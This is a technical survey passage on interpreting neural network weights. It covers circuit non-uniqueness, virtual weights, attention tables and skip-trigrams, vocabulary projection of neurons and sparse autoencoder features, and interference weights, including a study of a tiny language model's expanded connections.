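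The coefficient λ measures complexity by how precisely the weights must be specified. Each time the tolerance halves, specifying them takes λ more bits. In the Bayesian form of the theory, a solution's score on n examples is roughly nL + λ log n, where L is its average loss and lower scores are better. A simpler solution can therefore score better than a slightly more accurate one until there is enough data. Researchers can't compute λ directly in large networks, so they estimate it by sampling weights near w* and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

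Rescaling a neuron or rotating the stream changes the values of the weights but not λ. However, λ doesn't identify what the weights do. A neuron with weights (2, 3) responds only to positive inputs, while one with weights (−2, 3) responds only to negative inputs, and λ is 1/2 for both. Researchers can restrict the calculation to one attention head, or follow λ through training to see when the network's solution becomes more complex. This can show them where to look, but they need other methods to find out what the head computes.

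### Many explanations for one set of weights

Because of symmetry, many sets of weights can compute the same function. A single set of weights can also have many explanations, and invariant quantities don't help to choose between them.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation. They trained MLPs on Boolean functions such as XOR, keeping the networks small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. They tried two strategies. The first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then works out which logic gates it implements. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for parts of the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables should.

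Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies for explaining a network's behaviour, and neither gave a unique answer. When they found a circuit first and then interpreted it, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. When they started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in different places. In one network trained on XOR, they counted 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and 45,543 interpretations of them.

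The hand-built XOR network shows how one circuit can have two readings. On the four inputs, h₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2. If h₁ means "at least one input is 1", the network computes "at least one, and not both". If h₁ is a count of the 1s, the network counts them and subtracts 2 if both are present. Both readings fit every row of the table, but they predict different outputs if we give the network (1, 1) and force h₁ from 2 down to 1. Under the first reading, the output should stay at 0, because h₁ still means "at least one". The second reading correctly predicts −1. Better tests can eliminate some rival readings, but Méloux and colleagues found that interventions did not rule out others.

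In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) later examined how much this matters in language models. They searched five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, for circuits that copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They kept the task the same and varied how common the tokens were, which gave them 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated searches under the same conditions. Yet connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, a shared core retained at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that each search finds one of many interchangeable versions of the same mechanism. Their tests did detect a real difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, but the researchers didn't test for differences between features inside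 a component.

That conclusion may not generalise. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique, but reports that the rival circuits it examines are not functionally interchangeable. Researchers who find two circuits for one behaviour will have to test whether each can replace the other.

Redundancy accounts for some of the rivals. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. He selected 12 neurons for each question and overwrote their activations with values from the first step alone, which usually made the model favour "France" over "Paris". Then he tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting the full group changed the preferred answer, overwriting either of two subsets with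 no neurons in common also changed it. This was more common when the model was unsure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

Two subsets like these conflict only if an explanation has to name the smallest sufficient group. Both are running in the intact model, so a complete account would include both. Including both removes some of the non-uniqueness, but it doesn't settle disagreements over what the same neurons compute. Sparsity doesn't easily solve the problem either. In small networks trained on Boolean tasks, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found only a weak link between methods that encourage sparsity and unique circuits, while wider hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits.

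Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. This doesn't contradict the results of Méloux and colleagues, because two explanations can tie on a well-defined score. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether ties matter. If the aim is to predict and control a model, an explanation that does both may be good enough, even if it isn't unique. Accepting an explanation on that basis is risky, though, because someone who tested the two readings of the XOR network only on the four inputs would have no reason to prefer the right one.

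## Weights as connections between known units

The oldest way to explain a weight is to find out what the units at its two ends represent and ask whether a connection between them makes sense. For example, a positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector makes sense because wheels are evidence of a car. Much of the early work was on image models, where researchers could see pictures of what each neuron responds to.

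### A circuit in an image model

*Visualizing Weights* describes the method for InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron in such a network looks for the same pattern at every position in the image, and takes its input from a small patch of the layer below. Two connected neurons are therefore linked by a grid of weights, one for each relative position in the patch. The grid alone shows only where the weights are positive or negative. To show what each of the two neurons responds to, Voss and colleagues used feature visualisation, which generates an image that makes a neuron respond strongly.

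One of their examples is a neuron that detects cars. For each position in its patch, they took the neuron's weights to the whole layer below and generated an image of the pattern those weights jointly detect. The images showed car windows at the upper positions and wheels at the lower ones, so the neuron responds to windows above wheels. Unlike a collection of car photographs, this explanation predicts that an upside-down car would excite the neuron less.

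The neurons of interest are often more than one layer apart, so Voss and colleagues multiply the weight matrices in between, usually ignoring the nonlinearities, and call the result expanded weights. For instance, one neuron detects black-and-white centres by combining several neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Its expanded weights to one layer further back show that the combination in effect detects an absence of colour in the middle of the patch.

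Ignoring the nonlinearities can also hide a connection completely. InceptionV1 has boundary detectors, which respond where fine texture meets smooth texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. They take input from neurons that each respond to one of the two arrangements. In a simplified version, L and R are the amounts of fine texture on the left and right:

a = max(0, L − R)

b = max(0, R − L)

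boundary = a + b

The boundary detector outputs 1 when one of L and R is 1 and the other is 0. Without the nonlinearities, the sum becomes (L − R) + (R − L), which is always 0. The expanded weights therefore make the neuron appear to ignore texture, although it responds only to texture. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in the real network. One of their remedies is to measure the gradient on particular images, which requires running the network instead of only reading its weights.

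Voss and colleagues usually looked at a neuron's largest weights, because there were too many small ones to inspect. They don't know how much this leaves out, but they suspect that small weights could matter a good deal in the many neurons that are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

### Virtual weights

Connecting neurons in non-adjacent layers is easier in a transformer, because the residual stream has no nonlinearity of its own. Suppose an early neuron writes along the vector u, and a later neuron reads along the vector v. When the early neuron's activation is a, it contributes a(u·v) to the later neuron's input. The number u·v is a virtual weight, and it connects the two neurons as an ordinary weight would, however many layers lie between them. If u is (1, 2, 0) and v is (3, −1, 1), the virtual weight is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1. Rotating the residual stream rotates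 both vectors together, so the virtual weight stays the same.

Elhage and colleagues calculate all the virtual weights between two layers by multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix. The product covers only the direct path, so any influence the early neuron has on the later one through layers in between needs a separate calculation. Normalisation also scales the contribution, a(u·v), by a factor that varies with the input. A virtual weight can also be large without doing anything useful.

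### Attention as tables of tokens

To understand an attention head, we need to know which positions it attends to and what information it passes on. The simplest case is a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers. We can follow Elhage and colleagues in ignoring normalisation, biases and positional encoding.

Let eᵢ be the embedding of the token at position i, which is one row of the embedding matrix W_E. The unembedding matrix W_U converts the final residual stream into a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more likely next token. Let Aᵢⱼ be the share of its attention that a head at position i gives to position j. The head adds up the embeddings it attends to in these proportions and multiplies the result by W_V and W_O. The logits at position i are then

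eᵢ W_U + Σ Aᵢⱼ eⱼ W_V W_O W_U

where the sum runs over all heads and all positions up to i. The shares come from the scores derived earlier, eᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ eⱼᵀ. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that the shares add up to 1.

Replacing the individual embeddings with the whole matrix W_E gives tables with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

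- **The direct path, W_E W_U**, gives the effect of the current token on the next one. "Barack", for example, makes "Obama" more likely.
- **The query-key product, W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ**, gives the score between the current token and each token it might attend to.
- **The output-value product, W_E W_V W_O W_U**, gives the effect on each possible next token if the head attends to a given token.

A model has one direct-path table, and each head has its own query-key and output-value tables. A head's two tables can be studied separately, because if we record the attention shares on some text and hold them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens, and the output-value tables completely describe the heads' part of that function.

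### Skip-trigrams

Together, a head's two tables link an earlier token, the current token, and a possible next token, a pattern Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. In "keep … in mind", the head at "in" attends back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". They claimed that a one-layer attention-only model is an ensemble of skip-trigrams and bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens), and that both can be read directly from the weights.

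The largest entries in their tables make sense, although some require outside knowledge. For example, one skip-trigram completes "K" with "nes" after "Israel", as in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Most heads use much of their capacity for copying, which means that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues counted the copying heads using the eigenvalues of each output-value table. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying heads. They warn that the measure is imperfect, since a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

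The tables also predict mistakes. A head's attention depends on the earlier and current tokens, and its effect depends on the earlier and next tokens, but no single table covers all three. If a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs, which would be hard to explain from the model's outputs alone.

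However, the claim that these models are ensembles of skip-trigrams is mathematically false, because softmax makes the attention each token gets depend on the scores of all the others. If "keep" has a score of 3 and 19 other tokens have scores of 0, "keep" gets 51% of the head's attention. If the text also contains a token with a score of 6, that share falls below 5%. The skip-trigrams for "keep" then lose over nine tenths of their effect, even though none of its entries have changed.

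The competition lets a one-layer model compute things that no set of skip-trigrams can. One example is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. After Q, the model has to predict T or F from the first two letters, which is XOR again. In an ensemble of skip-trigrams, the letters A, B, C, D and Q each add a fixed amount (a, b, c, d and k) to the logit of T minus the logit of F. The strings ending in T require a + c + k and b + d + k to be positive, so their sum, a + b + c + d + 2k, must be positive. The strings ending in F require a + d + k and b + c + k to be negative, but these have the same sum, so no choice of numbers works.

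Two attention heads solve the problem. If B is present, one head attends almost entirely to B and writes nothing. If B is absent, it attends to the second letter and raises T for C or F for D. A turns off the other head in the same way, and if A is absent, that head raises F for C or T for D. In each head, the entries for C and D look like ordinary skip-trigrams and don't show that an A or a B elsewhere in the text can turn them off.

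Elhage and colleagues mention in passing that softmax depends on every token the head could attend to. A single table entry therefore can't be read as a rule with a fixed effect, although the full tables still determine the output exactly if one applies softmax to all the scores together. To know how often a rule applies, one has to know which tokens tend to occur together in text, and the tables don't contain that information.

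Size is a separate problem, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand the model as one might understand a large database, in that they know how it works but it contains too much for anyone to keep in mind.

A second attention layer lets heads connect to each other as well as to tokens. For example, a first-layer head can copy each token's identity to the next position, and a second-layer head can use that information in its keys. When the current token is "Mr", the second-layer head can then find the position just after an earlier "Mr" and copy the name from it. Elhage and colleagues call the second-layer head an induction head, and they found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The search depends on the virtual weights between the two heads, so a table of token pairs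 for the second head alone would not reveal it.

### Reading a vector as words

Larger models have many layers and MLP neurons, but their first and last units are still tokens. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by W_U therefore gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the vector is (1, 2), and the columns of W_U for "cat", "dog" and "tax" are (1, 1), (0, 1.5) and (−1, 0). The scores are 3, 3 and −1, so the neuron promotes "cat" and "dog" and slightly suppresses "tax". This method is called vocabulary projection, and the scores are the neuron's virtual weights to the output. It works on any vector that a unit writes to the stream. For the vectors a unit reads with, using the embedding matrix instead shows which input tokens would activate the unit.

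A projection gives a clear answer only when the vector has a single meaning, and most neurons' weight vectors don't. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to split a neuron's weight vector into parts that each have a single meaning. They use kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is the average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴, where μ is the mean of the scores z and σ is their standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 10 tokens out of 1,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 98.

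Other researchers had already identified neurons in two language models that each encode a single concept. Avrahamy and colleagues found that the typical neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model, and 95% in the other. Their method, ROTATE, therefore looks for vectors with high kurtosis close to the original one. Starting from a weight vector w, it learns a reflection that turns w into a new vector v of the same length, by minimising

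1 − cos(w, v) − λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores)

The cosine term keeps v close to w, and λ sets how strongly kurtosis counts. After finding one such vector, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, the method masks the tokens that stand out in it and searches again. They did this 50 times for each weight vector, without running the model on any text.

They tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, open models from Meta and Google. A language model wrote a description of each channel, then 40 passages that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching passages activated its neuron significantly more than the others did. The share of channels that passed ranged from 46% in the worst layer to 71% in the best. Descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features that aligned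 with the same neurons passed 33% to 49% of the time, and random ones 17% to 25%.

The channels describe neurons better than the alternatives do, but in both Gemma layers more than half of them failed. Although the search uses no data, the language model that wrote the descriptions saw passages as well as each channel's top tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues also chose layers whose weights align well with the vocabulary.

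Researchers removed one channel at a time from a neuron's output vector and had the model put the remaining vector into words. The removed channel's top tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often, while removing a different channel from the same neuron made those tokens slightly more common on average. This is good evidence that the channels are separate parts of the vector, but weaker evidence about the neuron's role in ordinary text, because the prompt consisted of words to repeat, with the weight vector in place of the last one.

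ROTATE's clearest advantage over activation-based methods was on passages that activate a neuron moderately. Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channels' descriptions into one description per neuron and had a language model compare it with a description based on the neuron's strongest activations. On passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, the model preferred the ROTATE description 63% to 69% of the time. On the 100 strongest passages, ROTATE roughly tied with another baseline, which used both activations and vocabulary projection. A neuron's weights are the same for every passage, but a description based on its strongest activations can miss what it does the rest of the time.

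### Tokens are not enough

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain et al., 2025) measured how many transcoder features can be described by tokens alone. Each feature has an encoder vector that determines when it is active and a decoder vector that it writes to the residual stream. The paper's method, WeightLens, starts with the tokens whose embeddings line up unusually well with the encoder vector. It also finds earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to the feature and adds the tokens that describe them. It then runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature.

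This last step eliminated most features in two of the three models. WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Where it succeeded, its descriptions were usually at least as clear as those based on activations, and they were better at predicting inputs that would activate the feature. However, they covered fewer of the inputs that activate it. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think this is because many features also depend on context.

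One such feature, in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, activates on references to things the text has already mentioned, often marked by words such as "this" or "the former". No list of tokens could describe it, since the same word may refer back to something in one sentence but not in another. Golimblevskaia and colleagues worked out its meaning by running the model on real text and tracing which earlier tokens contributed to the feature through attention. When WeightLens failed on a feature, descriptions based on activations also tended to be poor.

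### What sparse autoencoder features do

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders for three models, using two separate projections. The input projection multiplies a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix to estimate which tokens activate the feature. The output projection multiplies its decoder vector by the unembedding matrix to estimate which tokens the feature promotes.

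A feature counted as semantic if its projection picked out a coherent group of tokens. Its ten highest-scoring tokens had to be spelled alike and have similar embeddings, and its scores had to be concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled". Another promotes "ex", "Ex" and "EX", so "semantic" here covers spelling as well as meaning.

Based on the output projection, an average of 24.01% of features per layer were semantic in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62% in Gemma-2-9B. These percentages depend heavily on Liu and Deng's cutoffs. They set each cutoff at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half the features in that layer passed each criterion by design. Loosening the cutoffs to the 25th percentile would make about 50% of features semantic in both models, and tightening them to the 75th would make about 10% semantic. The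 pattern across layers is more reliable, because semantic features were most common near the beginning and end of the Gemma models and least common in the middle, whatever the cutoff.

Llama-3.1-8B shows why both projections are useful. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Llama uses two different ones. Measured by the output projection, almost none of Llama's early features were semantic, but over half were in the last layer. Measured by the input projection, semantic features were very common in the early layers and almost disappeared after the first third of the model. Early features seem to detect input tokens, and late ones to predict the next token. Someone who used only the output projection would wrongly conclude that Llama's early features were unrelated to words.

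To test whether the projections predict real effects, Liu and Deng ablated features while the model ran. They took 100 semantic features from each of 16 layers across Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and ablated each feature on the text that activated it most. As a control, they ablated a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length. They measured how much each ablation changed the logit of the semantic feature's top token. The semantic feature caused the larger change in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with about 0.02 to 0.13 for the control.

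Removing a semantic feature therefore affects the token that its weights point to. The comparison with the control is less informative than it looks, because the control had no particular reason to affect that token and the two features probably weren't equally active. A feature adds its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, to the stream, and Liu and Deng matched only the vectors. The semantic feature was at its peak on the chosen text, while the control only had to be active. The same problem applies to their finding that removing semantic features changed the model's predictions more overall.

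About three quarters of the features in the Gemma models were not semantic, but some of these may still affect where the next layer's heads attend. Liu and Deng multiplied each decoder vector by those heads' query and key matrices to calculate how much attention each feature would give every other. In Gemma-2-9B, 53.8% of all features would give more than 95% of their attention to just ten others in at least one head. The figure was 39.5% in Gemma-2-2B and 9.8% in Llama. When Liu and Deng removed such features from a running model, the attention pattern changed more than it did for a control in at least 93% of pairs.

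Semantic features can also guide attention, so the two groups overlap. In most layers of the Gemma models, non-semantic features had somewhat stronger attention connections on average, but in Llama's early layers the semantic ones did. The calculation is also artificial, because it makes every feature compete with all 16,384 in Gemma's dictionary, while only a few hundred might be active at once on real text.

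Other non-semantic features may represent context, like the one for things already mentioned, or pass information to later layers. Some may be artefacts of the autoencoder that the model doesn't use. The projections don't distinguish between these cases. A feature that fails the test has no clear connection to individual words, but it may still have a clear meaning.

### Faults in the features

A virtual weight is the dot product of two vectors, so an error in either vector causes an error in the weight. Suppose a feature's true vector and a later neuron's input weight vector both have length 1 and are at right angles, so that the virtual weight between them is 0. If a transcoder recovered the feature's vector only as accurately as in the earlier test with known units, the estimated virtual weight could be as large as 0.7, and a researcher would see a strong connection that doesn't exist.

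Interpreting weights as connections between features carries over any fault in those features. If a neuron has several meanings, each of its weights does too. If a transcoder has memorised a common input as a feature, one can correctly calculate the virtual weights to and from that feature, but they describe a unit that the network doesn't have.

Errors in how a dictionary divides up features are harder to notice. Suppose a later neuron responds to red with a weight of 2, but the dictionary has only the four combinations of colour and shape from the earlier example. The table will show a weight of 2 from red squares, 2 from red circles, and 0 from the other two. Every entry is correct and easy to interpret, but the table splits the network's single connection from red into two.

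A larger dictionary can also make connections seem to disappear. Liu and Deng point out that an autoencoder with more features may split one feature into several that are active together. If one feature has a connection of strength 5, and the autoencoder divides its decoder vector 60:40 between two features, their connections have strengths of 3 and 2. A researcher who inspects only connections above 4 will find the original and miss both replacements, although their combined effect is the same. Liu and Deng suggest this as one reason fewer features passed their attention test in Llama than in Gemma, whose dictionary is half as large.

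A dictionary of features can also be incomplete. A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly, and the part it misses belongs to no feature. Any table of connections between features therefore omits that part, even though every later layer receives it along with the rest of the residual stream.

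## Connections that do no useful work

Even with a complete and correct set of features, some of the virtual weights between them would serve no purpose in the computation. Researchers call these interference weights. They arise when two layers represent more features than they have dimensions, because the connections between those features then pass through a space too small for each one to be set independently. Interference weights can be large, so their size doesn't distinguish them from useful connections.

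### Three features in two dimensions

A small network has to copy three features from its input to its output through a layer with only two dimensions. It can give each feature a direction in that layer, 120 degrees from the other two: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each output reads along the direction of its own feature. The virtual weight from a feature to an output is then the dot product of two directions:

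| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output 1** | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Output 2** | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Output 3** | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The 1s on the diagonal do the copying. The −0.5s don't help with the task and exist only because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to one another.

These connections usually do no harm. If only feature 1 is active, the outputs receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both active, outputs 1 and 2 are each 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are active, every output is 0.

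When each feature is present on one input in 20, independently of the others, the squared error averages about 0.004 per input. Keeping two features at right angles and dropping the third would give an error of about 0.05. Training therefore produces weights that represent all three features, despite the −0.5s.

Negative overlaps are easy to handle because a ReLU removes their effect whenever the target feature is absent. Positive overlaps produce false readings, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats them as the harmful kind. In the pentagon described earlier, each feature registers at 0.31 on its neighbours, and a ReLU lets that through. Adding a bias of −0.31 would block it but would also lower the feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the same trade-off, in which a nonlinearity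 can suppress small interference but shrinks the true values as well.

### Two definitions

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, give two main definitions. (They ask readers to treat the note like preliminary results that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.) The first compares the network with an imaginary uncompressed one that has a dimension for every feature:

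observed weight = ideal weight + interference weight

The ideal weight is the one the uncompressed network would have. In the example, the ideal table has 1s on the diagonal and 0s in the other six places, so the interference in each of those six is −0.5.

The second definition uses ablation: a virtual weight is interference if removing only that weight doesn't raise the loss. Removing the −0.5 weight from feature 2 to output 1 has no effect when only one feature is active, and it corrects output 1 from 0.5 to 1 when features 1 and 2 are both active. This weight therefore counts as interference under both definitions.

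The two definitions disagree in other cases. Compression tends to shrink useful weights, so a connection that should be 1 might come out as 0.7. This weight contains −0.3 of interference by the first definition, but it is useful by the second because removing it would raise the loss. Correlated features can also cause disagreement. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, an overlap between them can improve the reconstruction of both. An uncompressed copying network would have no connection between these features, so the overlap is interference by the first definition but useful by the second.

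One experiment based on the first definition would be to treat every virtual weight as a separate parameter, continue training, and see which ones disappear. Olah and colleagues expect interference weights to disappear, but they note that if a feature has a slight second meaning, the loss will slightly favour keeping some interference. Training could also change what the features mean, or add useful connections that the compressed network never had room for. The experiment is impractical for a large model, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features.

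### Toy models

Olah and colleagues first trained a network to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. Only 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights do any copying. They then trained a second network on the same task from different random starting values. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They stopped these runs early because this made the results look more like those from a real language model. With full training, the useful weights agreed perfectly between the networks, but the interference weights still did not.

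In this toy model, discarding small weights would remove most of the interference, but that doesn't work in real models. In a one-layer language model that Anthropic had studied earlier, the useful connections from a feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) overlapped in size with those that made no sense.

To reproduce the overlap, Olah and colleagues replaced copying with a more complicated target:

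y = max(0, Ax − 0.1)

Here A is a table of connections among 128 features, which are divided into eight blocks of 16. Only about a tenth of the possible connections within each block exist, so there are roughly 200 real connections, with strengths between 0 and 1. The network had to reproduce A through 16 dimensions. All 16,384 virtual weights were now nonzero, and the useful ones overlapped in size with the rest.

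A third experiment helps explain why interference can be so large. It used two sets of 100 features, and only features from one set could be active on any given input. The virtual weights between the two sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. A connection between two features that are never active together doesn't increase the loss, so training doesn't limit its size. Anthropic researchers saw something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial language models, where many virtual weights connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

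### Cheap proxies

Removing virtual weights one at a time takes too much computation in a large model, so Olah and colleagues tried quicker ways of guessing which weights are real. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas. In the table below, U is the virtual weight, x is the activation of its source feature, y is the activation of its target feature, and E is the average over inputs. on(·) is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. The last two columns apply each formula to the three-feature network, again with each feature present on one input in 20.

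| Proxy | Formula | Feature 1 to output 1 | Feature 2 to output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | U | 1 | −0.5 |
| Frequency | E[on(x) · on(y)] | 0.050 | 0.0024 |
| Expected attribution | U · E[x · on(y)] | 0.050 | −0.0012 |
| Target-weighted attribution | U · E[x · y] / E[y] | 1 | −0.0125 |

The useful weight is only twice as large as the useless one in raw size, but about 21 times as large when measured by frequency, 42 times by expected attribution and 80 times by target-weighted attribution. These proxies separate the two weights more clearly because they account for how rarely features 1 and 2 occur together.

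To test the proxies on the second toy model, Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They considered the results much more promising when they scored each missed weight in proportion to its effect on the loss, instead of counting all misses equally. This scoring seems reasonable, since missing a connection that barely matters does little damage to an explanation.

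However, frequency and expected attribution both ignore inputs on which the target is inactive, so they miss a connection's effect on the inputs where it successfully suppresses its target.

Arora and colleagues rebuilt the second toy model, but they reproduced its behaviour reliably only after fixing the weights that lead into the 16 dimensions. They object to ablating weights individually because weights can interact. If either of two connections is enough to activate a feature, removing one does no harm, but removing both does a lot. Someone testing one weight at a time would therefore discard both.

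Their alternative learns a score for every weight. At each training step it picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k weights with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. This and a gradient-based method were far better than the four proxies at identifying the real connections in A. Keeping only the highest-scoring weights reduced the loss below that of the intact network, as expected if the discarded weights were harmful.

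### A language model with every connection written out

Turner, Wu and Batson trained a very small language model for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, so that they could look for interference in a real model. It has one layer, a residual stream with 256 dimensions, four attention heads and about 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and code. They left out normalisation and biases so that each path through the model is a fixed product of matrices. They also trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP layer.

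They then multiplied out the matrices to get every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and accepts 1,024 positions, which gives 5,120 possible inputs:

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Input to output | 21.0 |
| Input to feature | 21.0 |
| Feature to output | 16.8 |
| Input to output, through attention | 83.9 |
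| Input to feature, through attention | 83.9 |
| Input to input (attention scores) | 104.9 |

The last three rows are large because each of the four heads has its own table. The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. The expanded model gives the same outputs as the original if one adds back the transcoder's errors.

Turner and colleagues use the second definition of interference and measure two things. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

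effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists how much the weight adds to the logit of each possible next token, and Var_p is the variance of those amounts when each token counts in proportion to the probability p that the model gives it. (Variance is the right measure because adding the same amount to every logit wouldn't change the predictions.) The result approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that goes straight to one output token j, the formula becomes

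effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the source, which is 1 when the input token is present and 0 otherwise. Take a weight of 2 from a token that makes up one in every 1,000 tokens of text. If the model gives j a probability of 0.3 whenever that token appears, the effectiveness is 0.00042. If the probability is 0.00001, the effectiveness is about 21,000 times smaller, although the weight is the same size.

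Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed. For a weight that goes to one output token, it is

helpfulness = E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw · (1 if j is correct, otherwise 0)]

With w = 1, s = 1 and pⱼ = 0.3, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.21 when j is the wrong token and raises it by 0.79 when j is the right one. The weight therefore helps overall if j is right more than 21% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, and Turner and colleagues needed about a billion tokens of text to estimate the average effects for a sample of weights.

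### From "IN" to "utions"

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter, which appears in capitals in the title of an academic paper. After the token "IN", the model has to predict the final "E". The direct path from the input scores "Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP layer scores "ATION" highest. The model still predicts "E" because it is the only token that all three paths score fairly highly.

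The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any output goes to "utions". That pair never occurs in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths give "utions" such a low probability that increasing it hardly matters. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", and the top of the list consisted of plausible endings in capitals.

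This is the clearest evidence so far that interference weights exist in a trained language model. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly chosen feature cannot explain the result.

Large weights aren't always misleading. One transcoder feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and those weights are very helpful. Another feature responds to word endings in French and other European languages, but its largest weights go to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though some harmful weights remain near the top.

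Position in the text has little net effect on a feature that responds to line breaks in code, even though the feature's largest positive weights come from position. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The effective weights are mostly negative ones from spaces and other blank tokens. Attention detects that the text is a list of declarations in code, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to anything there except a line break. Neither position weight is interference in the sense that "utions" is, but someone who read only one of the two paths could wrongly conclude that the feature depends on where a line break occurs.

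### Why the filtered model is still dense

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them would leave a small set to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the least effective. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats (the unit of cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms), while assigning every token equal probability gives 8.32. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first instead raised the loss far more.

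Even 15% of 331 million is about 50 million weights. Keeping only 1% of the 331 million, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original model, made performance much worse.

In a sample of 7,765 weights, about 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Tens of percent were still helpful when counting only weights whose confidence interval excluded zero. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in each of the six groups the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Harmful weights were common, but their effects were weak enough that the helpful effects in the sample added up to about 13 times the harmful ones.

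Turner and colleagues also estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. Keeping only the 2.43% would leave about 8 million virtual weights, nearly three times the number of weights in the original model. That might be worthwhile if each one were easy to understand. But finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every virtual weight, and nobody knows how well the model would work with all the others removed at once.

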